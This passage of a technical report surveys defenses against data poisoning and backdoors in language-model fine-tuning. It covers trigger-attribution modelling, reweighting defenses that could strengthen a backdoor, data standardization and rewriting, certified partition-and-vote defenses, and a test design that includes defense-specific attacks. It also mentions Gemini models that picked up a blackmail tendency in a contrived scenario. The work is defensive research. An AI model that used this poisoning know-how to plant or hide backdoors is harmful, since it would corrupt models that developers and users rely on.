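They model this with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Suppose the poisoned examples show a trait of strength θ. The model attributes a part t of it to the task and a part g to the trigger, and fails to learn the remaining part r, so that t + g + r = θ. On average, the fit then minimizes

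n_p r² + (a + q n_c) t² + c g²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c are the penalties on using the task and the trigger, measured in examples. A model that ties the trait to the task would wrongly show the trait on clean examples, so each clean example adds to that model's error.

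At the minimum, each part is inversely proportional to the number in front of its square. The trigger's share, L = g/θ, is therefore

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Ordinary questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the number task, so L is also the fraction of the trait that appears in the answers. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a much weaker feature than the whole task. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, perfectly matching clean data (q = 1) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the trait divides as follows:

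| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this account. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal representations in the direction that an instruction to answer in German would move them. After training on poison alone, the representations moved 100 units in this direction for prompts from Michael and 51 for other prompts, too little to change the language of the answers. After training on the mixture, they moved 600 units in this direction for prompts from Michael, but almost at right angles to it for other prompts.

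The formula underestimates the effect of poison alone. It gives an L of about 0.03 however much poison there is, yet Gemma answered in German more than half the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists. For a set of fixed size, the formula puts the peak at a poison share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q = 1. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of about 0.2 to 0.3. The formula also doesn't account for batches, so it doesn't predict the decline that occurs when clean data greatly outnumbers a small amount of poison.

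A separate theory gives only weak support for non-monotone harm. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a linear classifier trained partly on examples with an added trigger and a flipped label. If the trigger is strong enough, the classifier's learned response to it rises and then falls as the poisoned fraction grows. However, under the paper's formula for squared loss, the fall is at most a ninth of the peak for poisoned fractions below one half, the range the theory covers. The classifier also relies less on the genuine features as the poisoned fraction grows, so the trigger has less to overcome and the attack may not weaken at all.

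### Reweighting toward the peak

The toy regression model implies that a reweighting defense could strengthen a backdoor, but no experiment has tested this.

In a weighted regression, the total weights of the poisoned and clean examples replace n_p and n_c. Softmax weights, like those in Hu and colleagues' Scheduler, have a fixed sum, so any weight taken from the poisoned examples goes to the clean ones. Suppose, with the same constants, that a file has 29,700 poisoned examples and 300 clean ones, each starting with a weight of 1. The defense can lower the poisoned examples' share of the weight while keeping the total at 30,000, or it can leave the clean weights at 1 and let the total fall.

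| Poison's share of the weight | L with a total of 30,000 | L with clean weights left at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.17 | Below 0.01 |

When the total weight is fixed, cutting the poison's share from 99% to 30% more than quadruples L. Each clean example then has a weight of 70, which supplies the contrast the file lacked. L doesn't return to its starting value until the share falls to about 1.2%. Without normalization, lowering the poison's weight always lowers L. Effective contamination is the same in both columns, so predicting the harm also requires knowing the total weight.

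A filter could have either effect, depending on how long training lasts. If the defender discards poison and trains on the remaining examples for the same number of steps, the clean examples get more updates, as they do when the total is fixed. If the defender instead makes the same number of passes over the smaller set, the clean examples' influence stays roughly the same.

This problem arises only when the poison's share starts above the peak. For q = 1 the peak is at 50%, so a contributor who supplies 20% of a file starts below it, and cutting that share to 5% lowers L from 0.76 to 0.49. The main concern is a customer who uploads a file that is almost entirely poison. That customer could have chosen a more effective mixture anyway, so the defense gives them no new power, but it could turn a file that looked harmless in testing into one that installs a backdoor.

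### A set of unsafe fractions

When harm can fall as poison increases, one number no longer separates safe mixtures from unsafe ones. For a given kind of poison and a given way of training, let H(e) be the harm at effective contamination e, and let τ be the most harm the defender will accept. The breakdown point then gives way to a set of unsafe fractions:

U = { e : H(e) > τ }

If harm always increases with e, this set is everything above a single threshold. In the regression model with q = 1 and a total weight of 30,000, L exceeds 0.5 when the poison's share is between about 5.3% and 94.9%. With a total weight of 3,000, L never exceeds 0.34, so no fraction is unsafe by that standard. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that the same poisoned fraction could produce a high rate of German answers in a large fine-tuning set and none in a small one.

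The breakdown point defined earlier still exists, because it allows for the worst poison an adversary could choose, including a smaller amount than the limit. It is at or below the lower edge of any such set. If effective contamination starts above the upper edge, a defense has to bring it below the lower edge, because a partial reduction can make a safe mixture unsafe.

### Scoring examples one at a time

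The 5,000 poisoned lists do no visible harm alone, but they create a backdoor in the mixture. A score based only on an example's own content would be the same in both cases, so a defender could not use it to decide when to remove the lists. Testing a whole batch of suspect data has the same weakness if the provider trains a model on that batch alone. For the reward-hacking examples, the provider would have measured a misalignment rate only 2.4 percentage points above that of the untrained model. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be more informative, though the provider would still have to include the trigger to detect a backdoor.

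Gradient and bilevel methods avoid this limitation in principle, because their scores depend on the rest of the fine-tuning set. But a trusted set of refusals would not lead a bilevel method to lower the weights of these lists.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that poison can pass screening that checks each example separately. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that a language model can work well as a judge when a behavior is obvious in individual documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. The judge in Rosser and Lee's experiment may have done so well because its target was openly risky financial advice.

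### Standardizing the data

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag identifying the model that wrote it. If poisoned and clean examples have no consistent difference in their prompts, the fine-tuned model has no trigger to learn. They leave tests of this defense to future work, but in their ablations, removing the names from every example brought the rate of German answers to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

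They found a similar result when they mixed 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with 30,000 general instructions. When the risky examples had their own system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 49% to 54% of questions under that prompt. When the risky examples used the same ordinary prompts as the rest, the rate was 3.4% to 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which feature to remove. A provider could standardize names, dates and formatting without knowing the trigger, but it cannot standardize an example's topic without destroying what the model is meant to learn from it. Clarke and colleagues warn that this could matter when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of the specialized models has an unwanted trait, its specialty could act as the trigger.

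### Rewriting the examples

A defender can also keep every example and rewrite it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes finding the most similar entries in a collection of benign text for each training example. A second language model then rewrites the example, with those entries and a set of safety instructions in its prompt. The defender fine-tunes on the rewritten set, so they do not have to identify the poisoned examples or estimate ε.

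The paper tests this on four models with one to eight billion parameters. Across five backdoor attacks, the average attack success rate was 74.6% with no defense, 30.7% with rewriting, and 40.2% with rewriting that used safety instructions but no benign examples. Of the tested defenses that leave the training data unchanged, the best lowered the rate to 49.0% by altering how the finished model generates text.

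A second test used poison without a trigger, at 2% of a set of 5,000 examples. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defense | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7 | 57.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2 | 70.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 76.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 72.0 | 33.4 |

Rewriting removed much of the damage, but both Llama models still complied with far more harmful requests than before fine-tuning. If the defender accepts at most 20% compliance, the safety breakdown point of either Llama model is no higher than 2% even with rewriting.

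The defense moderately increased computing time. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting, training and evaluation took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 without the defense. Average scores on seven general benchmarks stayed about level or rose slightly when the models trained on a rewritten instruction set. Those benchmarks would not show whether rewriting had changed a customer's own facts, such as a 30-day refund period. Like some other defenses, the method also needs trusted data, in this case a benign collection that the adversary has not touched.

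Replacing an example's response can remove an unwanted trait when deleting the example does not. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini models had picked up from the model that wrote their fine-tuning responses, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, taking the responses from a different model removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. One possible reason is that a new response teaches the model what to do, while deletion leaves it to generalize from the remaining data. A reweighting defense can't supply a new response, and the most it can do to remove an example's influence is to give it a weight of zero, which is equivalent to deleting it.

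Rewriting examples might also defeat the kind of poison that Clarke and colleagues studied, by changing both the trigger in the prompt and any trace of the trait in the response. Nobody has reported testing it on that poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that neither screening examples nor paraphrasing them reliably removed one hidden influence.

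## Proved tolerance and measured tolerance

A successful attack with 5% poison shows that a defense's breakdown point is at most 5%, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is higher, because different poison might have worked. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. The Bayesian Data Scheduler's low harmful scores, even at 100% poison, therefore don't establish a lower bound on its breakdown point.

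A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no set of poisoned examples up to a given size can change a particular output. Certificates for many prompts together limit the harmful score. If a model answers 95% of harmful prompts safely, and each of those answers is certified against up to 30 poisoned examples, then 30 poisoned examples cannot push the harmful score above 5%.

### Splitting the data and voting

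Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates by dividing the training set into k parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every input. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so poison cannot move clean examples to other parts. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Adding or removing one example then changes one part and at most one vote.

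Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20. Each vote that the adversary switches from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead of 60 by two. After 29 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and the output is the same. A 30th change produces a tie, which may change the output. The vote tolerates 29 changes, or about 0.3% of a set of 10,000 examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may belong to a different part, so the same vote tolerates only 14 altered examples.

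The defender can calculate this without the clean set. If the models trained on the suspect set vote 80 to 20, any set within 29 changes of the suspect set gives the same output, including the clean set if the adversary made no more than 29 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger does not already work on models trained without poison.

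Increasing the number of models, k, raises the largest possible certificate, which is about k/2 changes, but leaves each model with less data. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each. Individual models averaged 49.5% accuracy, but their vote was 93.4% accurate, and the median test image was certified against 509 changes to the 60,000 training images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 require more data per model. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.2% and the median certificate was nine changes. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the median test image had no correct answer to certify.

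The method does much better if the adversary can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs the labels in its own part only to name the classes. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. Fine-tuning has a similar advantage, because every model starts from pretraining, which an adversary limited to the fine-tuning set cannot change.

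### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next, so a passage is as secure as its least secure token.

Stability guarantees that poison cannot change the output at all, and validity guarantees that poison cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 100 models split 40, 35 and 25 between three harmless openings, and none votes for a harmful one. Changing three votes can put the second opening ahead of the first, which breaks stability, but the harmful opening needs 26 votes to win outright, so validity holds against far more poison.

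In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools, using a different 100 examples for each copy. For the median request, an adversary would have to make at least 249 changes to the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to replace the chosen call with another valid one. This certificate covers incorrect choices too, and only 67% of the choices were correct, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

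The 0.5% is close to the highest value this design allows. If each model trains on c examples, a set of n examples supports n/c models and certificates of at most about n/(2c) changes, which is a share of 1/(2c). The table compares this ceiling with the median certificate in four experiments:

| Task | Examples per model | Accuracy of the vote | Ceiling | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
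| Handwritten digits | 20 | 93.4% | 2.5% | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 70.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Traffic signs | 784 | 89.2% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Tool calls | 100 | 67% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Running 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made requests about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

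The results for preference data are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used DPO on Anthropic's HH dataset with 20 models, so no certificate based on a simple vote could exceed nine changes, which is less than 0.01% of the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs. Depending on the model, 10% to 46% of first tokens were stable against nine changes. A run-off between the leading tokens raised this range to 42% to 62%.

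Validity lasted longer. On average, the models could not be made to follow the dataset's unsafe response for the first 20 to 25 tokens with one change, or for the first eight or nine tokens with nine changes. This rules out only one wording of a harmful answer, but an adversary may accept any other.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. Their evidence is indirect, because the two experiments used different tasks and numbers of models. The tool-calling models agreed more often relative to the ceiling, but models have fewer ways to disagree when choosing from a list of tools than when starting a free-form answer. A fair comparison would apply both training methods to the same task with the same number of models.

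Models can also agree when they have learned little. When the models voted on five-token phrases, later phrases were often more secure than earlier ones because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusals. An ensemble that refused everything would have perfect certificates, just as an estimator that always returns 5 never breaks down.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than they could certify. In the worst case for an ordinary model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the vote. Splitting the data at random leaves about 10% of each part poisoned, but voting suppresses a behavior that most models do not show on a given prompt, and each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000. The result is encouraging, but the proved tolerance is still nine changes.

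### Learning only from comparisons

A defender can also limit poison by letting the model learn very little from each example. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose a random change to a small part of a model, test whether it improves the model across the whole dataset, and use only the yes-or-no result to choose the next change. Users can also supply the result by voting for the version they prefer. The published bound on the chance that poison alters the final model is

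(2m + 1)b / √(2πs)

where s is the number of independent users or examples voting in each comparison, m is the number of votes the adversary can alter each time, and b is the number of comparisons. Altering m votes can reverse a comparison only if the clean result is within m votes of an even split. The proof limits the probability of each of these 2m + 1 results and adds up the risk over b comparisons.

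The constant in this bound is too small by a factor of two. The proof uses 1/√(2πs), which is 4.0% for 100 voters, as the highest possible probability of any exact count. But if each voter is equally likely to choose either version, the probability of a 50–50 split is 8.0%. Doubling the bound corrects the error without changing how the bound depends on m, b and s.

The tolerated number of altered votes grows like √s/b. With 150 comparisons, the corrected bound stays below 10% if the adversary alters up to three votes per comparison among 100 million users, or up to seven among 400 million. The tolerated share of users therefore falls as the number of users grows, whereas partition-and-vote tolerates a constant share if the amount of data per model stays the same.

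For the 7,473 math problems and 150 comparisons in one of the experiments, even the published bound exceeds 1 when m is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every comparison is nearly tied. A provider could instead record the actual margins. If one version won each comparison by more than 2m votes, altering m votes in each could not have changed any result.

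This robustness also limits learning. After 150 comparisons, accuracy on the math test rose from 55.0% to 55.2% for one model and from 80.0% to 82.9% for another. A provider who needs to teach a new task might therefore need many more comparisons to reach the utility threshold, which would weaken the guarantee.

### Why reweighting lacks these certificates

With partition-and-vote, a poisoned example can affect only one model, but in most reweighting defenses it can affect every weight, because the scores come from a model or an average that the poison influenced. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle for this reason. Theorems like the one for SEVER bound the damage, but they rely on conditions that a defender cannot check without the clean data, and they do not certify individual outputs.

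Steinhardt and colleagues provide the main exception, an approximate certificate for linear classifiers that filter out points far from the center of their class. Let F be the set of points that would pass the filter, and let ε here be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For any parameters θ,

clean loss after training ≤ clean loss at θ + ε × (largest loss at θ of any point in F)

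Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned points, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the total at any θ. Since the loss on the poisoned points is never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean points cannot exceed that total either. The defender searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The certificate is approximate because it assumes that clean training loss is close to test loss and that the filter removes no important clean points.

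A filter protects better when the poison cannot influence it. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% with 30% poison when the filter used the true class centers. When the filter used centers calculated from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. They could still certify this more realistic filter at up to 5% poison. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the true centers, because text has many irrelevant features that an attacker can exploit.

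This certificate does not carry over to language models. It requires training to find the lowest total loss, which is realistic when the loss is convex, but a language model's loss is not convex. The bound also covers only the loss on clean data, so it does not limit backdoors.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, drop examples whose gradients have few close neighbors and prove that training then proceeds much as it would on the full data. Their analysis assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to existing examples, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes new ones. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the set of parameters that training could reach under any allowed poison. The method works with unmodified standard training algorithms, so a defender could in principle use it to certify a reweighted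 run. But the bounds would have to cover every example weight the poison could cause as well as every gradient, which would probably make them looser. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a certification framework that covers unlearning and differential privacy as well as poisoning.

Without a certificate, a defense's tolerance can be far lower than ordinary tests suggest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that got past a broad range of filters with just 3% poison designed to evade them.

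### The lethal dose conjecture

Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs c clean examples to get a particular input right. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defense can then tolerate more than n/c poisoned examples in a set of n, up to a constant factor. With n/c poisoned examples, a random group of c examples contains one poisoned example on average.

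For instance, suppose 1% of a file concerns refunds and a model can learn the refund period from one example. A random sample needs about 100 examples to include one about refunds, so the conjectured limit is about 1% of the file. That agrees with the earlier argument that an adversary only has to match the number of clean examples on the disputed question.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks, matching groups of inputs to their labels and memorizing the labels of unrelated inputs. For bell-shaped clusters, they prove limits on c and on the tolerated poison that fit the same pattern. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote, which can tolerate up to about n/(2c) changes, is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. The same is then true of Finite Aggregation, an extension in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic)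 Finite Aggregation* (2022) that uses each example to train several models.

The defense should then improve if each voting model can learn from less data. Wang and colleagues achieved this by training the models on automatically varied copies of the images. At similar accuracy, the certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

The conjecture seems too pessimistic when labels are noisy. If 60% of the labels for an input are correct, a majority vote must use about 65 of them to be right 95% of the time, so n/c is about 1.5% of the data. But to force a tie in a large set, an adversary would have to add wrong labels equal to 20% of the data. If only 51% are correct, the two figures are about 0.015% and 2%. The second figure is about 13 times the first in one case and more than 100 times in the other, so no single constant can cover both. *What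 Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time and may overestimate how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because the same poison may not work on many inputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of this limit. For a fixed c, the conjectured tolerance grows in proportion to n, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely grows.

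### How to test a reweighting defense

Since reweighting defenses for language models lack certificates, their evaluation depends on finding the strongest attack. A tester should fix the contamination model and both thresholds in advance, then try several kinds of poison, including openly harmful answers, a backdoor, and refusals of harmless requests. The tester should also design at least one attack for the specific defense, for example by submitting only the examples it weights most heavily.

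The tester should also vary the size of the set, since a test at one size cannot separate the effect of the poison's share from that of its count. A simple design uses three sizes and three counts:

| Size of the set | 10 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If the damage depends on the share of poisoned examples, the three cells with 1% poison should give similar results. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, results should be similar within each column. The number of training passes should be the same at every dataset size, because changing it would also change how often the model sees each poisoned example.

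For each cell, the tester should report the highest harm and the lowest usefulness any attack caused, even if the two came from different attacks. The smallest poisoned share at which either result crosses its threshold is an upper bound on the breakdown point for that size of set. If no attack crosses a threshold, the tester can report only which attacks failed and at what levels.

Testing each of the nine cells with four kinds of poison and three random seeds requires 108 fine-tuning runs. That is feasible for small models, since Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 runs to study a single backdoor.
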